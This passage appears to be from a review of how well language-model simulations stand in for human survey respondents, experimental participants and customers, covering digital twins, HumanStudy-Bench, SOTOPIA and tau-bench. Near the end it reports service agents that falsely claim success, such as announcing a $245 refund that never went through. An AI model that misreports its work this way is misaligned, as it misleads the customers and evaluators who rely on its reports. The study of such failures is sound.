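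The interview twins did much better than always guessing the most common answer, which seems to conflict with these results. The scoring may be part of the reason, though the questions probably matter more. The GSS figures count only exact matches, while the Twin-2K-500 and mega-study scores give partial credit for near misses, which favours guessing an average.

### Four kinds of persona in a Dutch panel

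In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used LISS, a panel that has repeatedly surveyed the same Dutch households. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and used them to predict later answers, which is close to how a survey company might use twins. They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks. In the task shown here, they used each person's answers to one-off surveys to predict that person's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023.

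The simplest persona had 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household type. The second added a written profile summarizing the person's earlier answers. The other two also retrieved the earlier answers most relevant to each question, either by shared words or by similar meaning. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly.

| Persona | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
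|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | – |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| With profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| With profile and word search | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| With profile and meaning search | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Years of survey history and a search system raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.3 percentage points, with more than half of the gain coming from the background facts. The personas did much more to bring the overall distribution of answers closer to people's. On a measure where 0 means the twins' answers to a question have the same distribution as people's, GPT-5.4 improved from 0.53 without a persona to 0.31 with the best one.

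Jia and colleagues also sorted the people into groups with similar answers, did the same with the twins, and checked whether the groups matched. In 11 of the 12 combinations of persona and model, the groups matched about as well as they would by chance. A marketing team that used these twins to sort its customers into types would probably put customers in the wrong ones.

### Which questions twins answer better

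The twins in the Dutch panel matched people most closely on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and least closely on social integration, leisure and personality. They also did better on questions that most people answer alike, and for people whose answers follow a common pattern. The average answer is also a good prediction in those cases, which makes this last result less encouraging.

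In the mega-study, the correlation across people was higher for questions about reasoning, technology, personality and conflict than for questions about politics or those where one answer sounds more respectable than the others. Jia and colleagues compared distributions of answers instead, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree about politics and personality. A twin population can have the right share of conservatives even if many individual twins don't match the politics of the people they imitate.

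In several of the studies, twins do better when the persona already contains something close to the question. Ahn and colleagues found that question-specific knowledge of the individual accounted for 13.4% of the differences between people on ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, the parts of the persona most related to personality did nearly as well as the whole persona.

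This probably explains the unusually good results in *Synthetic Personalities*, which built twins of 500 people from a German household panel. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the mega-study's, and with one model the full persona raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over no persona. The researchers had split a single set of survey questions at random, so the persona often included answers to questions similar to the held-back ones about someone's job or home. The mega-study's questions covered topics that the original survey had hardly touched.

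Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report on a benchmark from MIT and other institutions, describes a test of this difference. The researchers interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy. When the questions introduced a new situation, the best score was 68.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, people agreed with their own answers 85.7% of the time two weeks later. Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy, and Qwen2.5-32B's score on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% with more rounds.

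On the health care questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's view would change only 49.4% of the time. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. An interview can show that someone worries about taxes without showing how large a tax rise it would take to change their mind.

### Do the answers measure the same thing?

A digital twin may get the right personality scores through a different pattern of answers than a person would. A questionnaire measures extraversion by combining answers to several questions, such as whether someone is talkative and whether they are full of energy. To compare scores between people and twins, researchers need each question to be tied to the trait about as strongly in one group as in the other, which psychologists call metric invariance.

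Zhang and Ma used the Twin-2K-500 personality data to test whether questions relate to the traits they measure in the same way in digital twins as in people. They tried four models and several levels of persona detail, and the relationships didn't match in any of the comparisons. More than half of the questions differed significantly, often because they were more strongly tied to the trait in the twins. For example, talkative twins tend to be energetic too, which is less consistently true of talkative people. A researcher who used twins to develop a new questionnaire could therefore conclude that its questions are more closely related than they are in people.

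The twins were also insensitive to time. Zhang and Ma used data from people who had answered the same questions at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the date and news in the prompt. The models usually identified the date, but their accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770.

Adjusting the twins' answers so that each question's average matched that of a sample of human answers removed most of the difference in average trait scores, but had little effect on the correlations across people. We would expect this from the item-mean study, since an adjustment that is the same for everyone cannot help tell people apart.

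### Replies from the people who build twins

In response to the mega-study, Park and colleagues ran several of its tests on their own twins. Twins built from demographics alone reproduced the mega-study's poor result, agreeing with the model without a persona 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Twins built from the interview and survey were closer to the person, agreeing with them 73% of the time and with the model without a persona 64% of the time. These twins also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic stereotype, and they showed almost no political lean.

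Park and colleagues point out that some groups may be harder to predict because their answers are less stable on a retest. The GSS accuracy of their best twins differed by 2.7 percentage points between education groups, but people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points. The results for race are less reassuring. When the first version of the paper came out, Park told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that interviews made models less likely to fall back on "race-based generalizations", but in the current version, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 1.8 points larger with interviews than with demographics alone. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report from September, found digital twins especially prone to error for Black adults and Republicans.

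Park and colleagues agree that their twins are still too rational in economic games. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park explains that companies train frontier models to solve problems with right answers, and says that simulating people needs a fundamentally different kind of model. Park's company, Simile, sells such simulations, and three of his coauthors on the twin study are cofounders or shareholders. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

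Other supporters expect better training and more personal detail to help. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the remaining problems tractable and recommend context-rich prompts and fine-tuning on social science data. The results of fine-tuning depend on the training data. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and its GSS accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. But Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on 170 social science experiments and found that it accounted for 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments and only 0.7% in 40 new ones. GPT-4o mini without that training accounted for 1.8% in the new ones.

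Peng and colleagues object that outsiders cannot fully check the interview results because the transcripts are private. Researchers can now apply for the survey answers and the twins' responses, but not for the interviews, which remain closed to protect the participants. To test the two camps' claims fairly, researchers could interview some of the Twin-2K-500 participants, build new twins from those interviews, and give them the mega-study's questions. Park and colleagues paid $60 a person for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, so interviewing 500 people would cost about $30,000 at that rate.

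## Checking groups of agents against findings about people

Digital twins that predict individuals poorly could still be useful when a researcher only needs to know how a group responds. For example, a health ministry may want to know whether a vaccine wins more support when it is described by the lives it saves or by the deaths it fails to prevent. The ministry doesn't need to know which people change their minds, and errors about individuals might cancel out in the average. Researchers test whether they do by rerunning published experiments on simulated participants and comparing the group effects with the original results.

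### Rerunning a published experiment

In a 1977 study, Ross and colleagues asked people whether they would walk around campus wearing an advertising sign, and how many of their peers would agree to. Those who agreed expected more of their peers to agree than those who refused did, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a rerun with agents, each agent reads the same request and answers both questions, and a program applies the original statistical test to all the answers. The comparison needs only the published results, because no agent has to match a particular person from 1977.

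Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, checked groups of agents against the findings of 12 studies of people published between 1946 and 2003. Their platform, HumanStudy-Bench, uses a language model to screen papers, extract each study's design and draft the code, and people check its work. The studies cover individual judgement, strategic games such as splitting $10 with a stranger, and social psychology. Nearly all the original participants were university students in the United States, Britain, Canada or the Netherlands.

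Classic findings sometimes fail to replicate, so Liu and colleagues scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. That research tested the same or a very similar comparison for 21 of them and supports only the broader effect for the other 24. They ran ten models with four agent designs each, using 6,588 simulated participants for every combination.

### Agreement on whether an effect exists

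The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether people and agents lead to the same conclusion. It begins with the Bayes factor (BF), which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect exists is

π = BF ÷ (1 + BF)

With π_h for the human data and π_a for the agents' data, the simplest form of the score is

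PAS = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

This is the probability that the effect exists in both groups or in neither. One test in the false consensus study gives a Bayes factor of about 100 million for people, so π_h is practically 1. If the agents' data give a Bayes factor of 0.15, π_a is 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 0.13, and PAS is also 0.13. (The example comes from an earlier paper on the same platform, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in February. It gives the result as about 0.20, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

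If the agents' data favour neither conclusion, π_a is 0.5 and PAS is 0.5, regardless of how people behaved. The 40 combinations of model and design had overall scores from 0.359 to 0.589, so with this form of the score, many of them would score lower than agents that provide no evidence.

However, most psychological hypotheses predict a direction, and Liu and colleagues use three states for these: a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect.

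PAS = π_h+ × π_a+ + π_h− × π_a− + π_h0 × π_a0

This lowers the reference point. Agents whose data favour neither conclusion now have probabilities of 0.25 for each direction and 0.5 for no effect, because the two directions split the 0.5 assigned to "an effect exists". Their score is 0.25 × (1 + π_h0), which is 0.25 when people clearly show an effect and 0.5 when they clearly show none. Tests with no direction, such as a comparison of three groups, keep the two-state form and its reference point of 0.5. The reference point for the whole benchmark is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5, so an overall score of 0.45 is not necessarily below it.

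Agents that give the same answers in every condition would do even worse. With enough participants, their data would strongly support "no effect", so they would score close to 0 wherever people clearly show an effect.

Even a perfect simulation would not score 1, because some of the human results are uncertain. Liu and colleagues simulated repeats of the human experiments at their original sizes, treating the published effects as true, and the repeats scored 0.848 on average. The best combination of model and design scores well below that.

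Although the average score was near 0.46, a quarter of the scores for individual tests were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1. An agent design that reproduces one finding almost perfectly may therefore not reproduce another at all.

### Agreement on the size of an effect

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects, expressed on a common scale:

ECS = 1 − MSE ÷ V

MSE is the average squared difference between the human and simulated effects, and V is what that average would be if the two sets of effects were uncorrelated. An ECS of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose three effects measure 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in people and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 in agents. Each simulated effect is exactly twice the human one, so the ordinary correlation is 1, but MSE is 0.31, V is 0.55 and ECS is only 0.44.

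The highest ECS was 0.292, from GPT-5 Nano when instructed to act as a human participant, compared with 0.972 for the simulated human repeats. GPT-5 Nano's effects had about the right average and spread, but their correlation with the human effects was only about 0.30. It produced roughly the right mix of large and small effects, but many of them were for the wrong findings. This is a serious problem if the health ministry wants to know which of five possible messages will work best.

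### Missing, exaggerated and weakened effects

Where people showed an effect in a definite direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. In one problem about a disease outbreak, people prefer a guaranteed outcome when the options are described as lives saved, but prefer a gamble when they are described as deaths. The agents often chose the guaranteed outcome with both wordings. The ministry's question about vaccine messages is also about how wording affects people's choices.

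Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, excluding cases where the human effect was close to zero. In one study, people read about a company chairman who knowingly causes a side effect. 82% called the side effect intentional when it was harmful, and 23% did when it was helpful. The typical figures for agents were 95.7% and 0%. In another study, students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student. The gap was 1.71 points for people and typically 0.63 for agents.

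Exaggeration was more common than weakening, which agrees with earlier work. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons in which simulated effects had moderate to high correlations with human effects but were too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, reproduced 73–81% of main effects in a large replication of psychological experiments, but only 46–63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The simulations also often produced significant effects where the original researchers had found none.

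### How much the persona helps

The four designs add information in steps. The blank design has no persona, and the role-play design adds an instruction to act as a human participant. The third design adds facts such as age and gender, and the fourth adds a life story. These are the PAS results for four of the models, with the average for all ten:

| Model | Blank | Role-play | Demographics | Backstory |
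|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.515 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.589 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.422 | 0.472 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.476 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.440 | 0.432 | 0.427 | 0.394 |
| Average of ten models | 0.460 | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.470 |

A full backstory raised GPT-5 Nano's score by 0.074 and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.066, compared with no persona. On average, telling a model to act as a human participant did not help. Adding demographics to that instruction raised the average score by 0.034, and eight of the ten models improved, but the 95% interval across studies runs from −0.008 to 0.076, so the gain might not hold for another set of experiments.

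Gemini's overall score fell with the backstory, but the effect differed by category: its score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on individual judgement and fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. A researcher would therefore want to include the backstory when studying judgement but not when studying bargaining. Each category has only four studies, though, so one unusual study can change a category's score considerably.

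The wording of a prompt can also affect the score. When Liu and colleagues reworded the demographic prompt in two ways without changing its information, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the campus drinking study varied by 13.3 percentage points. The score varied by 24.4 points when they changed the whole design. In the other three combinations of model and study that they checked, rewording had a smaller effect, between 1.3 and 6.0 points.

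The scoring rules can reverse a conclusion about a persona. In the earlier paper, the backstory raised Gemini 3 Flash's PAS from 0.416 to 0.477. That paper still included individual hypotheses that lacked support from later research, and it averaged the tests within each finding on a log-odds scale, where scores near 0 or 1 have a very large influence. For example, scores of 0.999 and 0.3 average 0.95 on that scale, but 0.65 with the ordinary average that the later paper uses.

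The result for mixing models also changed. In the earlier paper, taking each response from one of the ten models at random did significantly worse than a typical single model. In the later paper, a similar mixture scored 0.522, and only one of the ten single models beat it. Researchers who chose an agent design based on the earlier results should recheck it.

### When predicting nothing would pass

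HumanStudy-Bench mostly uses experiments with clear human effects, so agents that ignore the experiment score badly. Other evaluations can reward them. A common method counts a simulation as accurate if its effect is within a set tolerance of the human one, after allowing for uncertainty. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, worked out when a flat prediction of zero would pass such a test:

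size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < tolerance

Suppose the tolerance is 0.20 standard deviations. If the human effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, the left side is about 0.12, so a prediction of zero passes. If the human effect is 0.30, that prediction fails. Researchers can do this calculation before running any agents.

Shao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's published predictions for 70 US survey experiments. The predictions passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but predicting zero every time would have passed on 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed. The other 16 passes are much better evidence. A simulation with no real response and as much noise as GPT-4's would be expected to achieve only 1.58 of them, so GPT-4's predictions reflected something about how people respond.

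They also reran two experiments on attitudes to climate change with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of the experiments told some of its US participants that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. On four planned comparisons of what people intended to do, Sonnet passed three and a prediction of zero would have passed all four. On beliefs about what other people think, the human participants moved by 0.351 standard deviations and Sonnet's personas by 0.065. (Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize this last result after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.)

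### Famous experiments in the training data

Every study in HumanStudy-Bench is well known, and models have probably learned about most of them in training. A model that has learned that people call harmful side effects intentional could reproduce the result of the chairman study without simulating anyone.

In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing two studies and by replacing the studies' names with general descriptions. Across four models, the average PAS for the chairman study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 when paraphrased and to 0.916 without names. For the trust game, in which players decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, the average fell from 0.352 to 0.321 when paraphrased and to 0.345 without names. Liu and colleagues also asked two models to identify the studies. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the chairman study every time and GPT OSS 120b only 5% of the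 time, yet both scored above 0.99 on it. DeepSeek identified the trust game in 95% of runs and GPT OSS in 65%, but they scored only 0.293 and 0.353 on it, respectively.

These results show that recognizing a study isn't enough to reproduce it. Shao and colleagues found the same with Sonnet, which recognized the US climate experiment in all 20 attempts but barely changed its beliefs. However, the results don't rule out memorization where agents succeed. GPT OSS 120b may have learned the pattern in the chairman study without being able to name its author, and a paraphrase that keeps the same choices and moral contrast would still bring out that pattern. Experiments run after a model's training ended would better test whether it can predict an unpublished effect.

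### From individuals to societies

In all these experiments, researchers can average the agents' answers much as they would average survey responses. But when agents interact, one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's input, and small errors can build up. For example, an agent that is slightly too agreeable adds a small error to a survey, but in a discussion its agreement may prompt another agent to agree, and the group could reach a consensus that real people would not.

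In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers often present evidence about agents as if it were evidence about the society. Evidence that an agent remembers facts shows only that one component works. In older simulations, where programmers wrote the agents' rules by hand, an agent that didn't work was a bug, and nobody would have treated fixing it as evidence for a theory of society.

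One proposed scale runs from 0 to 3, with a simulated social network as its example. At level 0, researchers build the network and watch what happens. At level 1, they define a target, such as opinions separating into clusters, and show that the simulation produces it. This doesn't show why the clusters form, since the cause could be the prompts, the network or the software that ranks posts. At level 2, they propose a cause, such as the ranking software promoting posts that get strong reactions, and state which part of the simulation stands for which part of the real network. At level 3, they add evidence, for example by taking the agents' opinions from a real survey and testing whether polarization falls when they weaken the ranking software.

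A level 1 simulation may forecast familiar conditions well, but a company that wants to know what an untried ranking rule would do needs at least level 2. The scale helps less in deciding how much evidence is enough, because even weak evidence qualifies a simulation for level 3. Zhao and colleagues leave that judgement to each research field.

### When formatting changes the result

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a simulated outcome depends on choices that researchers might consider trivial. Two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and in each round each agent chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

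Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when it was written as a descriptive bullet list. Depending on the format, a researcher could have concluded that strategic agents learn to cooperate or that they don't.

The effect of the format varied by model. Ye and colleagues also compared games between two agents with games against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. The table's middle column shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two of the three formats (paragraph, list and table). The last column shows how much the difference between the paragraph and the list grew or shrank when the opponent was another agent rather than a fixed strategy.

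| Model | Largest difference between formats | Change when playing another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | +46.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | +48.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | +28.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 points | −8.8 points |

Interaction made three of the models more sensitive to the format and DeepSeek less sensitive. Testing each agent alone would have been a poor guide to how much the format could change the game's outcome, and testing only DeepSeek would have made the simulation look stable.

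*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When like-minded users were slightly more connected in the starting network, the share of interactions between users on the same side rose from 46.2% to 54.2%. If an echo chamber means that most interactions are with one's own side, this small change created one. But by another measure, users in both networks interacted with their own side more than chance would predict. The conclusion that the change created an echo chamber therefore depends partly on setting the threshold at 50%.

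The starting network, unlike the format of a persona, should affect a simulation's results, because real networks vary in how like-minded their users' connections are. A theory of cooperation gives no reason for the results to change when a persona is written in bullet points.

### What a robustness audit involves

Ye and colleagues argue that claims from a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind them, which they call robustness audits. Before an audit, researchers state their claim, list the choices they will vary, and explain which of these should matter in the real world. If the claim holds when those choices vary, they report it as robust. If it holds only under some realistic conditions, they limit it to those conditions. If it changes with something like formatting, they report that it depends on the implementation. If the evidence is unclear, they report that.

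Ye and colleagues argue that someone exploring ideas needs only a modest audit, while someone advising a government needs the strictest. This is part of their answer to the objection that testing every choice on every model would cost too much. Another objection is that all research methods are sensitive to such choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this and that simulations with language models need their own.

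The audits also need to be repeated. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2's simulated users ten posts at a time instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making users active more often had no significant effect. With the same model, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* found a significant effect from the activity rate but not from the number of posts. The setups may have differed in other ways, but a team relying on either audit alone would have worried about the wrong setting.

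An audit checks only whether a result is stable, though. Ye and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.2 with human players, so their results don't show which persona format, if any, makes it cooperate as often as people do.

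## Measuring whether the task was done

A recorded success can mean that a role-playing agent achieved its own goal or that the system it was testing works, and these two claims need separate evidence. For example, the simulated customer with the cracked kettle got its refund, but the shop learned little about its chatbot from that result.

### Goals and believability in SOTOPIA

An early test of whether role-playing agents achieve their own goals came from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*. In each scene, two characters meet and each has a private goal. For example, one wants to sell an antique chair for $90 and the other wants to buy it for $80. They take turns speaking, gesturing or acting until one of them leaves or the scene reaches 20 turns. GPT-4 then rates each character from 0 to 10 for goal completion. It gives a separate rating for believability, which here means behaving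 naturally and in line with the character's profile. (Five further ratings cover such things as keeping secrets and preserving the relationship.)

On 20 difficult scenes, people played some of the characters without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4:

| Who played the character | Partner | Goal completion | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 9.25 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 |
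| Person | Person | 6.15 | 9.10 |

People were clearly better than GPT-4 at getting what they wanted, a difference that an evaluation of believability alone would have missed. GPT-4's behavior in the transcripts may explain the difference. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so any bargaining could only push the price above its target. A person with the same target started at $400. GPT-4 was also quicker to suggest a compromise, and it used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

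The researchers picked these scenes because they were hard for GPT-4, so people's lead could be smaller in other scenes. The tie on believability is also less certain than the gap in goal completion, because when people played the characters, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for goal completion but only 0.27 for believability. However, human raters found similar overall trends.

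An agent's goal score also depends on its partner. In a scene where two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common, GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 repeatedly left its questions unanswered. Evaluators should therefore test agents with the same partners before comparing their scores.

Evaluators don't always want a high goal score. Walter, the simulated patient, aims to hide his pain. If he succeeds even when a nurse asks all the right questions, he has achieved his goal perfectly but is no use for training.

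The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but later researchers still scored task completion and believability separately. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows characters through a series of scenes, added an eight-item checklist for believability. One item is whether a character leaves promptly once the goal is settled, because characters often kept chatting about unrelated topics after both had got what they wanted.

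### What a professional role does to the work

When an agent plays a cardiologist for a user who wants a good clinical guideline, task success usually depends on the quality of the document rather than on beating an opponent. Ji and colleagues found that roles increased expert depth in most models but reduced compliance with checkable instructions in all of them. They also measured whether the output was complete and usable, and whether it avoided specific claims that the conversation didn't support. The table shows the change in percentage points when the user assigned a role.

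| Model | Complete, usable output | Avoiding unsupported details | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +12.5 to +16.1 | −2.5 to +0.1 | −24.5 to −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

One request asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction system. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it warned that the large volumes of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. (It is a little odd that a data scientist should be the one to bring out the medicine.)

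The judge was the largest Qwen model, which was also one of the models under test. Ji and colleagues therefore had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs. The gains in depth and completeness appeared with every judge and remained after adjusting for answer length. Results for factual correctness and for consistency between turns changed direction depending on the judge, so they are weak evidence. The loss of compliance is the firmest result, because a program checked it and the length of the answers does not explain it.

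Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles lead models to add more unsupported details, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the eight models improved slightly, no model got worse by more than 2.5 points, and the effect disappeared after adjusting for length, since longer answers have more room for such details. For a doctor reading the guideline, though, an invented statistic is just as harmful in a long answer. With a role, the largest Qwen model added unsupported details in 7.3% of its responses, and about a third of these were statistics.

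For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the role lowered compliance by 17 points and did not improve depth or completeness. Someone using that model for this kind of work would probably get better results without the role.

### How tau-bench decides

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a role-playing agent, a simulated customer, only to test whether another system works. It contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with an instruction that only the simulated customer sees.

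In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's rules allow one return or exchange per order, so the only correct result is a database in which the shop has accepted the bottle for return and changed nothing else. The service system's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

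reward = database match × required information

where each part is 0 or 1. The conversation can take any course as long as it ends in the right place.

This works only if each instruction has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the ones with low success rates, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. They also warned that a reward of 1 might not guarantee success. For example, a system that returns Mei's bottle without asking her to confirm would pass, even though it broke the shop's rules.

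They also wanted to know whether a system succeeds every time. If it succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs in a row would all succeed is

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, its pass^2 is 0.5, because both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs, but its average pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

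### When the check is wrong

Correct work can also fail the check. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts spend 89 hours reviewing 496 runs from four benchmarks, including tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Some checks required one exact database state when another was just as good, and some searched messages for exact text. Under such a search, a system that told Mei she would save "54 dollars and 4 cents" would fail because its message didn't contain "54.04".

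Tau-bench's tasks have been revised, but *J-tau* reported in October 2026 that the benchmark still contained tasks that nobody could solve and tasks with no single fixed answer.

A model judge is more flexible about wording, but its scores can be much less stable. LiveMCPBench, one of the four benchmarks, uses such a judge, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 evaluations of the same setup. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend having a program check the facts first. A model judge then scores only matters such as communication quality, and cannot overturn a failed fact check.

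### People in place of the simulator

Even a perfect check of task completion can overstate how well a service system performs if the simulated customers are too easy. In the study with 451 participants, Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people work through all 165 tau-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the service system. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

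One task involved returning an air purifier. When the system asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, introduced itself in full sentences and apologized for not having the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

Four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism. One of them, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulator is more like a person.

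To measure the resemblance, they built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares success rates, and the sixth compares the ratings that customers give afterwards. Each measure of behaviour uses the formula

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) ÷ (sum of the two values)

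For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The average can hide what a developer most needs to know. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, compared with 87.4 for people, yet it produced success rates among the closest to theirs. A shop that wants a rough success rate might accept a simulated customer that talks strangely, but it should not if it wants to know how its chatbot handles messages like "Daiki Johnson 80273".

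### Success according to the customer

After each conversation, the participants said whether the system had completed the task. They were about as likely to judge a conversation successful when it had officially failed (70.6%) as when it had officially succeeded (67%). They judged the other 33% of official successes unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Correct refusals cause some of the disagreement about successes. If the rules forbid a refund, the system passes by refusing it, even though the customer doesn't get the money.

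The failures are harder to interpret. The check may have rejected a good outcome, as in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. The system may have told the customer it had done something it had not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of tau2-bench and separated runs in which the system admitted it could not finish from those in which it claimed success, for example by announcing a $245 refund that had never gone through. A customer who believed that message would report a success. The participant may also have forgotten part of the instruction and left satisfied with the rest.

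The 451-person study does not separate these explanations, so 70.6% is not the error rate of the official check. The distinction matters because developers would need to repair the benchmark if the check is bad, but the system if the claim is false.

A simulated customer's opinion is not enough to establish whether the task was done. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as people, it rated the service system as more human-like than they did, by 55% of the rating scale, and rated task completion slightly lower.

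### Calibration error

Two overall success rates can match even when a simulator is wrong about almost every kind of task. Both human studies therefore use a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, compares the success rates with simulated and human customers at each level, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level × |simulated success − human success|)

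Suppose the kettle shop tests its chatbot on 30 easy tasks and 10 hard ones:

| Tasks | Share | Simulated customers | Human customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Hard | 0.25 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| All | 1.00 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |

The overall rates are identical, but the ECE is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30, or 15 points. The shop would waste time on hard cases that its customers can manage, and it would overlook failures on easy ones.

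An ECE of zero is not a realistic target, because groups of people also differ from one another. In the 451-person study, the ECE between human groups was 8.1 points. The 16 simulators in the paper's main results ranged from 9.6 points for GPT-4o to 22.0 for a model trained to sound human.

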